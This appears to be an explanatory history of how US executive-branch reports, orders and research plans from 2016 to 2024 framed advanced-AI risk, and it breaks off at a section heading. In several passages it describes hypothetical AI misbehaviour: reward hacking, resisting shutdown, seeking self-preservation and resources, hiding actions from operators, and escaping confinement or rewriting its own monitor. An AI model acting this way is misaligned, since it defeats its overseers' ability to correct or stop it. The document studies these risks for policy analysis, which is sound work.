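# How the US executive branch described the risks of advanced AI, 2016 to 2024

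## The documents, and how to read a change of emphasis in them

Between October 2016 and December 2024, three US administrations published orders, reports and guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do. In the earliest, advisers to President Obama wrote that fears of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should have little effect on policy. Officials in the first Trump administration wrote mostly about keeping the American lead in AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that listed "evasion of human control" among the dangers of the most capable models, and within days the Commerce Department announced an office to test such models.

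Federal research planners wrote in 2016 about AI systems that people might fail to control. By 2023, officials were raising the same problem in a different kind of text, and what anyone had to do about it afterwards had also changed. The same sentence commits the government to different things in a research plan and in an executive order, so the legal standing of each text matters as much as its wording.

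### Who speaks for the executive branch

The executive branch consists of the president, the White House offices, and the federal departments and agencies. Four bodies appear repeatedly in the history of AI policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. Departments write joint reports through the National Science and Technology Council, which OSTP oversees. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises agencies' spending and sends them instructions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and measurement methods.

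The documents covered here do not include the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, and congressional commissions do not speak for the president.

### Kinds of text and their legal force

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal officials. It has the force of law only if it draws on a power the president has from the Constitution or from Congress (Richards 2021). It mostly affects companies and private citizens indirectly, through what agencies then do. An order remains in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. Richards's *Executive Orders* traces a rule about union notices in federal contracts through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W.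 Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

Presidential memoranda differ from executive orders mainly in form. Those on national security are harder to study because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), each administration gives them a new name and many stay secret for years or decades. The public record on AI and security is therefore incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

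Agency guidance varies in how binding it is. OMB memoranda instruct other agencies. The March 2024 memorandum required them to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examines both duties. A Defense Department directive binds that department's staff. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is advice that any organisation may ignore.

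Interagency reports and White House white papers are not binding. OSTP stated that its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is "non-binding and does not constitute ...". *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) searched the public records of the 15 federal departments about a year later and found that five had mentioned it by name.

Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House have no legal force of their own either, and speeches don't change rules, but both can show what a president wants the public to hear. A department may also commission a study from outsiders. The State Department, for example, paid the consultancy Gladstone AI for an action plan on advanced AI that appeared in 2024. Commissioning a study is evidence of what officials wanted to know about, but the conclusions are the contractor's.

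A legally binding document does not guarantee that agencies will act on it. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 legal requirements from two Trump executive orders and one act of Congress, and could confirm from public sources that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of them. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably owed an AI plan under the 2019 order had not submitted one by late 2022. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so actual compliance may be higher.

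A binding document does not necessarily last longer than a voluntary one. Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal entities, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. NIST's voluntary framework, published nine months before the order, was still in effect in September 2026, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

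The main documents of the period, with their force at the time of issue, are these:

| Date | Document | Issuing body | Administration | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | National Science and Technology Council | Obama | None |
| Oct 2016 | *National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan* | National Science and Technology Council | Obama | None; guides research funding |
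| Dec 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | Executive Office of the President | Obama | None |
| Feb 2019 | Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI | President | Trump | Binds agencies |
| June 2019 | *Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* | National Science and Technology Council | Trump | None; guides research funding |
| Nov 2020 | Memorandum M-21-06, on regulating AI applications | OMB | Trump | Instructs agencies |
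| Dec 2020 | Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government | President | Trump | Binds agencies |
| Oct 2022 | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | OSTP | Biden | None |
| Jan 2023 | *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* | NIST | Biden | Voluntary |
| Jan 2023 | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems (revised) | Defense Department | Biden | Binds the department |
| May 2023 | *Strategic Plan: 2023 Update* | National Science and Technology Council | Biden | None; guides research funding |
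| July 2023 | Voluntary AI commitments | White House and seven companies | Biden | None |
| Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | President | Biden | Binds agencies; some duties for companies |
| Early 2024 | Action plan on advanced AI | Gladstone AI, for the State Department | Biden | None; contractor's views |
| Mar 2024 | Memorandum M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB | Biden | Binds agencies |
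| Oct 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | President | Biden | Binds agencies |

### Framing

Framing is the way a writer presents an issue. The usual definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993): a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and making them "more salient", or easier to notice and remember. Frames can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though one text need not do all four. In American news coverage during the cold war, for example, the problem might be a civil war abroad, the cause communist rebels, the judgement that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy US support for the other side.

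What a description omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but by only 22 percent when it was described as letting 400 die.

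The same can happen with AI. If an official presents it as a contest with China, the problem is that a rival may get ahead, and the remedy is more research money and fewer rules. Someone has to add the possibility that a faster race might itself cause accidents, because this framing leaves it out.

Entman also criticised researchers who add up positive and negative phrases, because a tally gives a passing remark the same weight as a central claim. The same objection applies to AI policy, where a single definition in an order may matter more than forty uses of the word "safety" in a report.

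### Six families of risk

Suppose an AI system helps run an electricity grid. If it misreads a sensor and causes a blackout, that is an accident, because nobody wanted the result and the engineers can step in and repair the fault. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, as attackers would if they had a model search the grid's software for weak points. Loss of control means a system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot reliably notice, correct or stop it. This would happen if the grid system hid its actions from the engineers and kept running after they ordered it to shut down. The line between an accident and loss of control is not sharp, because it depends on how much power people still have to intervene.

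AI systems can harm people's rights and jobs even when they work as their owners hoped. A lending model may predict repayment accurately and still turn down members of one racial group far more often than others. Call-centre staff may lose their jobs because an automated phone service answers questions well.

The risk that a rival country will have better AI is different in kind from the other five. The usual remedy is to build AI faster, which can conflict with the remedies for the others.

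Official vocabulary does not always distinguish these families, and "safety" is the least clear term. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which maps the words that occur together in policy texts, places "safety" in the American texts close to "harm", "security" and "service", each of which could apply to several of the six families. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher, claiming that people in AI took over terms from safety engineering, including "safety" and "red-teaming" (structured attempts to make a system fail), and stripped them of their old meaning. Whether or not that is fair, "safe" may refer to different risks in a 2016 report and a 2023 order.

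### Four degrees of commitment

Drafters can go a short way or a long way with a risk. They can name it, define it, attach a duty to it, or give an office the task of handling it. Four invented sentences about loss of control show the difference:

- Name: "Some experts fear that people may one day lose control of AI systems."
- Define: "'Loss of control' means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably notice, correct or stop it."
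- Attach a duty: "Developers shall test their largest models for loss of control and report the results to the Secretary of Commerce."
- Give an office the task: "The Secretary shall establish an office to test large models for loss of control."

A sentence that mentions a fear commits the government to nothing, and the same document may go on to dismiss the fear. A definition does little by itself, but lawyers can later attach duties to it, which somebody can then fail to meet. An office has staff who keep working on the problem after the drafters have moved on, as long as it is funded.

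Officials can take these steps out of order, for example by opening an office to deal with a risk that nobody has defined. The degree of emphasis also means little unless the reader considers the type of document. The word "shall" in a white paper is not binding, but a definition in an executive order can determine which companies have to report to the government.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied a similar but coarser scale to 684 federal documents with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. A document scored "minimal" on a risk if it mentioned the risk briefly with no specific measures, and "good" if it set out clear procedures. The category nearest to loss of control, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, appeared in 38 documents, 10 of which scored "good". Security flaws in AI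 systems appeared in 332, of which 73 scored "good". Most documents that mentioned either risk therefore did not set out clear procedures for it, but far fewer mentioned the first risk at all. These counts include proposed legislation as well as executive texts, they begin three years after Obama left office, and an AI model did the scoring.

### What documents cannot show

A president rarely writes an executive order alone. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, OMB reviews the draft and now also circulates it to agencies with an interest in the subject. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common, often with argument over the exact wording. Justice Department lawyers then check that the order is legal. The president seldom takes part before the end. Some important orders have skipped the process altogether, and there is no penalty for that.

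The published text is what survived this clearance, so it may differ from what officials believed. A risk may be missing because the drafters thought it far-fetched, because one agency struck it out, or because the discussion sits in a classified memorandum. A risk that does appear may be there because one official persisted. Readers cannot determine the reason from the final wording, but interviews and leaked drafts can sometimes settle it.

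Cause and effect are also hard to infer from the documents. Lage and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 departments did work in line with the *Blueprint* after its release. But several had started before it came out, others were carrying out earlier executive orders, and public concern had grown after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lage and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the departments' work to the *Blueprint*. The same caution applies to inferring that one official text produced another because it came first.

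### Earlier research

Most studies of how Americans framed AI policy deal with themes other than loss of control. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in the US debate. *Looking through a policy window* examines whether the ethical frame displaced older goals in federal policy. It concludes that advocates of the ethical frame won a good deal of attention, but that officials added their concerns to a traditional strategy of growth and national advantage.

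Other work compares administrations or countries. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) summarises an analysis by Adam Thierer, who argued that Obama and Trump took much the same "light touch" approach to AI. If that is right, a change of party does not by itself explain a change in how officials described the risks. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) builds on that work and also examines the story of AI as a threat to human survival, but its evidence is three manifestos from outside government.

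The dates and the choice of texts limit what these studies can show about the executive branch. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents, paying close attention to what they left out. The collection stops at the end of 2018, before the first executive order on AI, and mixes government papers with those of think tanks and consultancies on both sides of the Atlantic. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) covers the period after ChatGPT's release but concerns international initiatives such as the UK's AI Safety Summit.

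A ready-made list of risks can also lack a heading for a risk that a document mentions. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) finds 16 categories of risk in Biden's 2023 order and, at a finer level of detail, lists four kinds of harm to workers. Its broader headings include privacy, deception and discrimination, but loss of control has no heading of its own, although the order contains the phrase about evading human control.

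## General AI as a distant possibility: the White House report of October 2016

The Obama administration set out its view of AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of the report is about self-driving cars, drones, research funding, fairness, jobs and weapons. About a page deals with general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The report describes a future in which machines might drive humanity extinct, and explains why this possibility should have little effect on the government's next steps.

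### How officials prepared the report

On 3 May 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced several actions on AI. That month the National Science and Technology Council chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI to advise on policy and monitor the technology. Twenty departments and agencies joined it, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, along with seven White House offices. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at NIST.

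Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP held five public workshops with universities and other partners. They covered law and governance (Seattle), AI for social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person. Much of what officials later wrote about controlling AI systems came from the Pittsburgh workshop, which OSTP ran with Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June.

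OSTP also issued a request for information, a formal invitation to the public to comment. It did not consider answers longer than 2,000 words, and it had received 161 by the deadline of 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September, describing the senders as individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Slightly fewer than 161 people and organisations took part, because some sent more than one answer. X, a research company in the same group as Google, appears twice with almost the same text. The answers varied widely in seriousness. One member of the public asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, while some companies sent several pages on research priorities.

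### What respondents wrote about superintelligence

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the answers in full as *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They include a sharp disagreement about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), said on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute that AI might match or surpass human intelligence within decades. The institute warned that without significant research on safety and control, people might eventually struggle to make such systems behave as their designers intended, and accidents with very advanced systems could seriously endanger society.

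Two people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, sent separate answers along the same lines. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that researchers were worried about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal too well, not machines that become conscious and rebel, as they do in films. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how this could happen. Suppose designers give a system a goal that depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Because the goal places no limits on the others, the system will often push them to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. For example, a company might reward a delivery system for speed and low cost, forget to include noise, and end up with loud trucks on residential streets all night.

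Russell's other point bears more directly on loss of control. He argued that a sufficiently capable system would prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, even without a survival instinct, because both would help it complete almost any task.

The sceptics included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which described itself as the world's largest AI society, with over 3,000 members. It told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, though it gave no figures. In its view, successes at narrow tasks such as the board game Go had misled people into thinking AI systems had general intelligence.

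The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. This is a weak reply to MIRI, since Soares's argument does not involve sentience. Without claiming to know that runaway AI was impossible, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that nobody could quantify the risk, that alarming official language would invite bad regulation, and that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussion. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, likewise warned officials against "unfounded alarmist narratives".

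The two sides agreed on more than this language suggests. Bostrom's institute called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", and Soares also advised against broad regulation. Andrew Critch, the other MIRI respondent, did not think public fear was warranted yet, and worried that alarm would make experts defensive and lead them to dismiss the problem. AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Neither MIRI respondent asked for such a restriction.

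AAAI and MIRI disagreed more deeply about what kind of problem loss of control is. AAAI wrote that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system, so AI researchers could learn from existing safety engineering. Critch thought that superintelligent systems would pose some problems that nobody could observe in earlier machines. For instance, two AI systems might in theory cooperate with or threaten each other without exchanging a message, by simulating each other or proving theorems about each other's behaviour. If Critch was right, safety experience with machines such as aircraft and power plants would not be enough.

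### The argument for leaving policy alone

The National Science and Technology Council began with some people's prediction that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines far surpassed humans. In the worst version, people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council doubted that this process was likely, or even possible. In a footnote, it suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep increasing gradually after passing the human level.

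They then argued, in effect, from three premises:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best preparation for distant risks is to tackle present problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on long-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The White House report of October 2016 concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It said that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility of such AI, but that these concerns should not be the main driver of policy.

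The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the same policies are best whether or not the fears are justified, officials do not need to know the probability *p* that they are justified, and can leave the experts to argue about it. But a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* if the fears are justified is worth taking whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a probability above 0.1 percent is enough. The argument therefore works only if there were few or no worthwhile precautions of this kind in 2016.

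### How far away was general AI?

The report gave two reasons for thinking that general AI was distant. Decades of attempts to reach it by extending narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation or image recognition, had made little headway. Past predictions about AI had also often been too optimistic. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

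In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). But the report cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave human-level AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040.

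These two estimates are hard to reconcile, though they do not strictly contradict each other. If "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 percent by 2036, the probability would have to rise by more than 40 percentage points in the next four years to reach 50 percent by 2040. The report fairly called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" but did not apply the same caution to its own forecast. It also described a "current consensus" among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, while a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

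The White House report cited a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who expects it soon. The report also cited a review of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction, so the record of past forecasts does not settle whether the report was right to treat general AI as distant.

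Still, the worried respondents also expected a wait of decades. Critch gave median estimates between 2040 and 2050, and Bostrom's institute wrote that AI might not be powerful enough to threaten society for decades. The White House roughly agreed with them about the most likely date but gave less weight to the chance of an earlier one.

### Would the policies really be the same?

On regulation, the second premise was well supported in 2016. Neither the people most worried about superintelligence nor the sceptics wanted the government to regulate AI because of it. After the report came out, MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the report's recommendations on general AI reasonable. MIRI would have been among the first to object if the premise had been plainly wrong.

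The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on long-term risks, told OSTP that at least 5 percent of all AI funding should go to making AI systems robust, interpretable, aligned with human values and safe. The National Science and Technology Council estimated federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.2 billion in 2016, so 5 percent would have been roughly $60 million a year. The report recommended a steady increase in AI research, particularly basic and long-term research, but did not reserve any share for safety. A reader who thought fears about general AI were baseless might still support $60 million for safety, since unreliable AI causes trouble anyway, but would have no reason to fund work on systems much more capable than people, such as Critch's theory of how AI agents might threaten each other.

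The two cases differ most over how fast AI should progress. If the fears are unjustified, faster progress is mostly good. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, took this view at the New York workshop, saying his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. If the fears are justified, a race to build general AI is dangerous in itself. Critch, Soares and the Future of Life Institute each warned that developers who feared losing such a race would have a reason to cut corners on safety. Critch added that a misaligned superintelligent system could do much more harm than losing the race would do to any company or country.

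The objection is limited because these respondents were asking for long-term cooperation, while the premise covers only the near to medium term. But rival companies and governments need time to learn to cooperate, and officials who treat more AI as better in the meantime may make that harder. The report did recommend more contact with foreign governments, mainly to exchange information and collaborate on research, and not to slow a race.

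The third premise also has some merit. Critch agreed that some long-term problems already have smaller versions in present systems, and that working on these would help with the harder ones. Agencies that hire AI experts to regulate self-driving cars will also have those experts when something more dangerous appears. But Critch objected that other problems have no smaller version. A government that funds only work on problems it can already observe will be unprepared for those, and building a new research field is slow.

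The "same policies" argument was a reasonable case against new regulation in 2016, but a much weaker one for giving long-term risks little weight when allocating research money or deciding how hard to push for faster progress. It was also temporary, since it covered only "the near-to-medium term", and the report did not say when that term would end.

### Safety and control as an engineering problem

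The report returns to control some 25 pages later, in a passage titled "Safety and Control" whose argument does not depend on superintelligence. Experts at the workshops had told officials that worry about safety and control was one of the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. The report agrees that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. It describes the difficulty as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" full of objects and situations that nobody had planned for.

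Their examples came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others. Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the drafters quoted the paper's list of problems at length. It concerns an imaginary robot that cleans houses:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone.
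- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision, covers the mess up, or hides from people who might point out more.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask the owner about each item, but not very often, so it has to learn the right behaviour from limited feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it must not find out by experiment what happens when it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
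- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean factory floors, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

The robot has no ill will in any of these cases. It may be better than any human at finding dirt and still lack the common sense to avoid the socket. Reward hacking is the closest of the five to loss of control, because the robot works against its owner's wishes and makes this harder to notice, though the owner can still switch it off.

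The list does not include a robot that resists being switched off, although respondents had raised that problem with OSTP. Bostrom's institute proposed research on "interruptibility", or how to prevent an AI system from resisting human interference in order to collect more reward. Soares mentioned work on goals that would let people shut a system down without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. Such goals are hard to design. If the cleaning robot earns points for clean floors, it misses out on points while it is switched off. If the designers make up for this by giving it points for being off, it may find a way to get itself switched off. The "Safety and Control" pages cover accidents well, but they leave out the possibility that people can no longer stop the machine.

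The report draws its remedies from testing and from older branches of engineering. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection at the time was to list many possible bad outcomes and build tests to rule each one out. As an example of what can go wrong without enough testing, the report describes a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people as gorillas, although earlier tests had shown that it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos.

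The weakness of Moore's method is that somebody has to think of each bad outcome in advance. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its answer to OSTP that even with great effort people "cannot reliably think of what they've forgotten to think about".

The drafters also expected AI to develop as other engineering fields had, led first by talented amateurs working by intuition, then by skilled practitioners with rules of thumb, and finally by trained professionals with well-established theory. Bridge and aircraft engineering had reached the last stage, while AI was still partly an art. In Recommendation 19, the drafters asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to keep working towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. The analogy fits the cleaning robot well, because engineers can study many small failures and improve the next model. Critch objected that learning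 from failure is too dangerous with a superintelligent system, since the first serious failure could do permanent damage. Developers would need the theory before they switched the system on, even for a test.

The report mentioned the fear that machines would escape human control but did not require anyone to act on it. The companion research plan, published at the same time, treated long-term safety as a subject for federal funding.

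### Watching for milestones

In case general AI arrived sooner than forecast, officials at the workshops asked researchers how the government could recognise that it was getting close. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the researchers gave three kinds of answer. Some expected narrow systems to become gradually broader, and suggested that one milestone would be a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected AI methods to merge, so that one method could do what had previously required several. A third group would watch for solutions to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

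Three recommendations followed from this:

- Recommendation 10 asked the subcommittee to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and update the list as expert opinion changed. It was also to consider informing the public.
- Recommendation 11 asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries.
- Recommendation 12 asked companies to keep the government informed about their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon.

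This part of the report took general AI most seriously, but it is in tension with the "same policies" premise. A government that would do the same thing whether or not the fears were justified would have less reason to watch for signs of general AI. The premise leaves room for monitoring because it covers only the near to medium term, after which new information might call for new policies. But none of the three recommendations describes what officials should do when a milestone arrives, beyond reporting it to senior leaders, who would then have to work out a response from scratch.

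Recommendation 12 also relied on companies' goodwill. In 2016 most basic AI research came from academics and from commercial laboratories that regularly published their findings, so officials could follow much of it by reading papers. The report warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, progress would be harder to monitor and public concern might grow. But it did not propose any way to obtain the information if companies stopped sharing it, even though a company close to a milestone would have the most to report and perhaps the strongest commercial reason to withhold it.

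### Obama's interview with WIRED

Obama discussed the same questions in the November 2016 issue of the technology magazine *WIRED*, which he guest-edited. He chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, the interview appeared online on 12 October, the date on the report's cover letter.

MIRI picked out the passages on general AI, which Obama thought was "still a reasonably long way away". According to MIRI, he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security concerns. This instruction matched the report's order of priorities, and it carried more practical weight than the report because the president gave it to people who worked for him.

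Obama did, however, see "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He said he had spoken with people such as Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines. If people could see general AI coming over three or five decades, if it came at all, he said, then future generations, "or our kids, or our grandkids", would be able to "figure it out".

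This reasoning assumes that general AI will approach slowly enough for people to see it coming, which the milestones were meant to help them do. It also assumes that they will then have enough time to find a way to control it before they have to. Critch had doubted the second assumption in his answer to OSTP that summer. He wrote that a new field of research takes a long time to develop, so people had to begin at once if they wanted solutions well before they needed them.

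## Long-term safety and existential risk in federal planning documents

Andrew Critch wanted researchers to start early on controlling advanced AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) called for some of this work in the same month that the White House played down superintelligence. Officials revised the plan in June 2019, under Trump, and in May 2023, under Biden. All three editions have a chapter called "Strategy 4: Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", so readers can compare what three administrations wrote about long-term safety under the same heading.

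### Two sentences in the 2016 plan

A task force of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) wrote the first edition. NITRD coordinates federal agencies' work on computing. The task force's chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The task force was told to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. Research on controlling machines that do not exist yet is an extreme example of such an area, since no company can expect to profit from it soon.

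In Strategy 4, the NITRD task force gave several reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. For example, engineers cannot test every situation a system may meet, and a system that keeps learning after release may become unpredictable. The reason closest to loss of control is "goal misspecification". Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goals programmers write may differ from the ones they intended. Nate Soares of MIRI had described this problem to the White House that summer, but the task force presented it as a difficulty with AI systems in general.

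The chapter ends with a two-sentence subsection on long-term safety and value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend). In the first sentence, the task force wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software itself, rather than human programmers, makes substantial changes to the software. This definition does not require the software to become far more intelligent than people or to improve quickly, as it would in the runaway process that the White House doubted in its other report that October.

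The second sentence calls for four kinds of research. Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a warehouse, lets it rewrite its own code, and wants it to ship orders quickly without injuring anyone.

- **Self-monitoring architectures** would check that the system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals. If a rewrite speeds up the conveyor belts, the monitor would test whether they still stop when a worker gets too close. The check is worthless if the system can rewrite the monitor too. Elsewhere in the plan, the task force described a design that separates the monitor from the system doing the work.
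- **Confinement strategies** would prevent a system from getting out while people evaluate it. Engineers might run each new version on computers with no connection to the real conveyor belts or the internet. But they have to see enough of what it does to judge it, and every connection they add for this purpose is a possible way out.
- **Value learning** would let the system infer what its users want. This is harder than copying them. If the warehouse manager skips safety checks in busy weeks, a system that imitates her may conclude that she does not care about safety.
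- **Value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification** would come with a mathematical proof that the system's goals survive any change it makes to its own code.

Small risks add up when a system keeps changing itself, so a proof may be worthwhile even if engineers could test each new version. If each rewrite has an independent 99.9 percent chance of leaving the system's goals intact, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

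If the designers had misspecified the warehouse system's goals, a proof of this kind would guarantee that it kept the wrong goals through every rewrite, so people would need a way to change them from outside. The task force did not ask for research on this. In its response to the White House, which MIRI reprinted in part, Bostrom's institute had proposed four research topics, including value learning and "interruptibility" (keeping a system from resisting human interference). Only value learning made it into the subsection. The nearest thing to interruptibility in Strategy 4 is a remark that people tend to trust systems that let them take back control when they want to, as a vehicle's manual controls do. That remark describes ordinary machines and sets no research goal for self-modifying ones.

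### What the Trump administration kept and added

Both sentences appear word for word in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). Officials left the old text of Strategy 4 almost unchanged and added new material before it, so the subsection would have stayed in unless someone deliberately removed it. Its presence therefore does not show that anyone in the Trump White House was worried about self-improving AI.

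Most of the new material is about attacks, in which hostile people trick an AI system into doing the wrong thing, corrupt its training data so that it learns the wrong thing, or get it to reveal private information. In one sentence, the council also wanted methods for the safe "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" that would keep up with the technology as it became more capable. The council did not define containment, but it may cover more than the confinement described in 2016, which applied only to systems under evaluation.

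The 2019 update also lists what agencies had started under Strategy 4 since the first edition. IARPA had two programmes on the security of AI systems, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had one on resisting deception. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". Self-modification, confinement and value learning do not appear on the list. Agencies may have funded such work through ordinary grants, but a dedicated programme resulting from the 2016 request would probably have appeared here.

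The public had not pressed the government on long-term safety either. NITRD invited comments on the 2016 plan from 26 September to 26 October 2018. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a summary released from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, lists nine prominent themes, including biased data, workers' skills and faster adoption of AI, but not long-term safety. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had all written to the White House in 2016, but none of them is among the respondents in NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018).

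A few respondents raised safety or control. OpenAI asked the government to prioritize AI safety research. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted an obligation to terminate any system that people could no longer control. The research plan did not include one, and was unlikely to, because the council had deliberately kept policy and regulation out of the document.

The computer scientists' association AAAI (2018) appears to have had more influence on the wording. It resubmitted its 2016 passage on safety, which likened AI to other autonomous systems. Both AAAI and the council referred to "existing practices in safety engineering" in other fields and to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems", which is probably not a coincidence. But the council wrote of "potential misbehavior" where AAAI had written of loss of control. It also added that problems specific to AI would require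 new techniques, which is closer to Critch's view than to AAAI's. AAAI also repeated its doubts about superintelligence, but the subsection on self-improving AI stayed in.

### Existential risk by name

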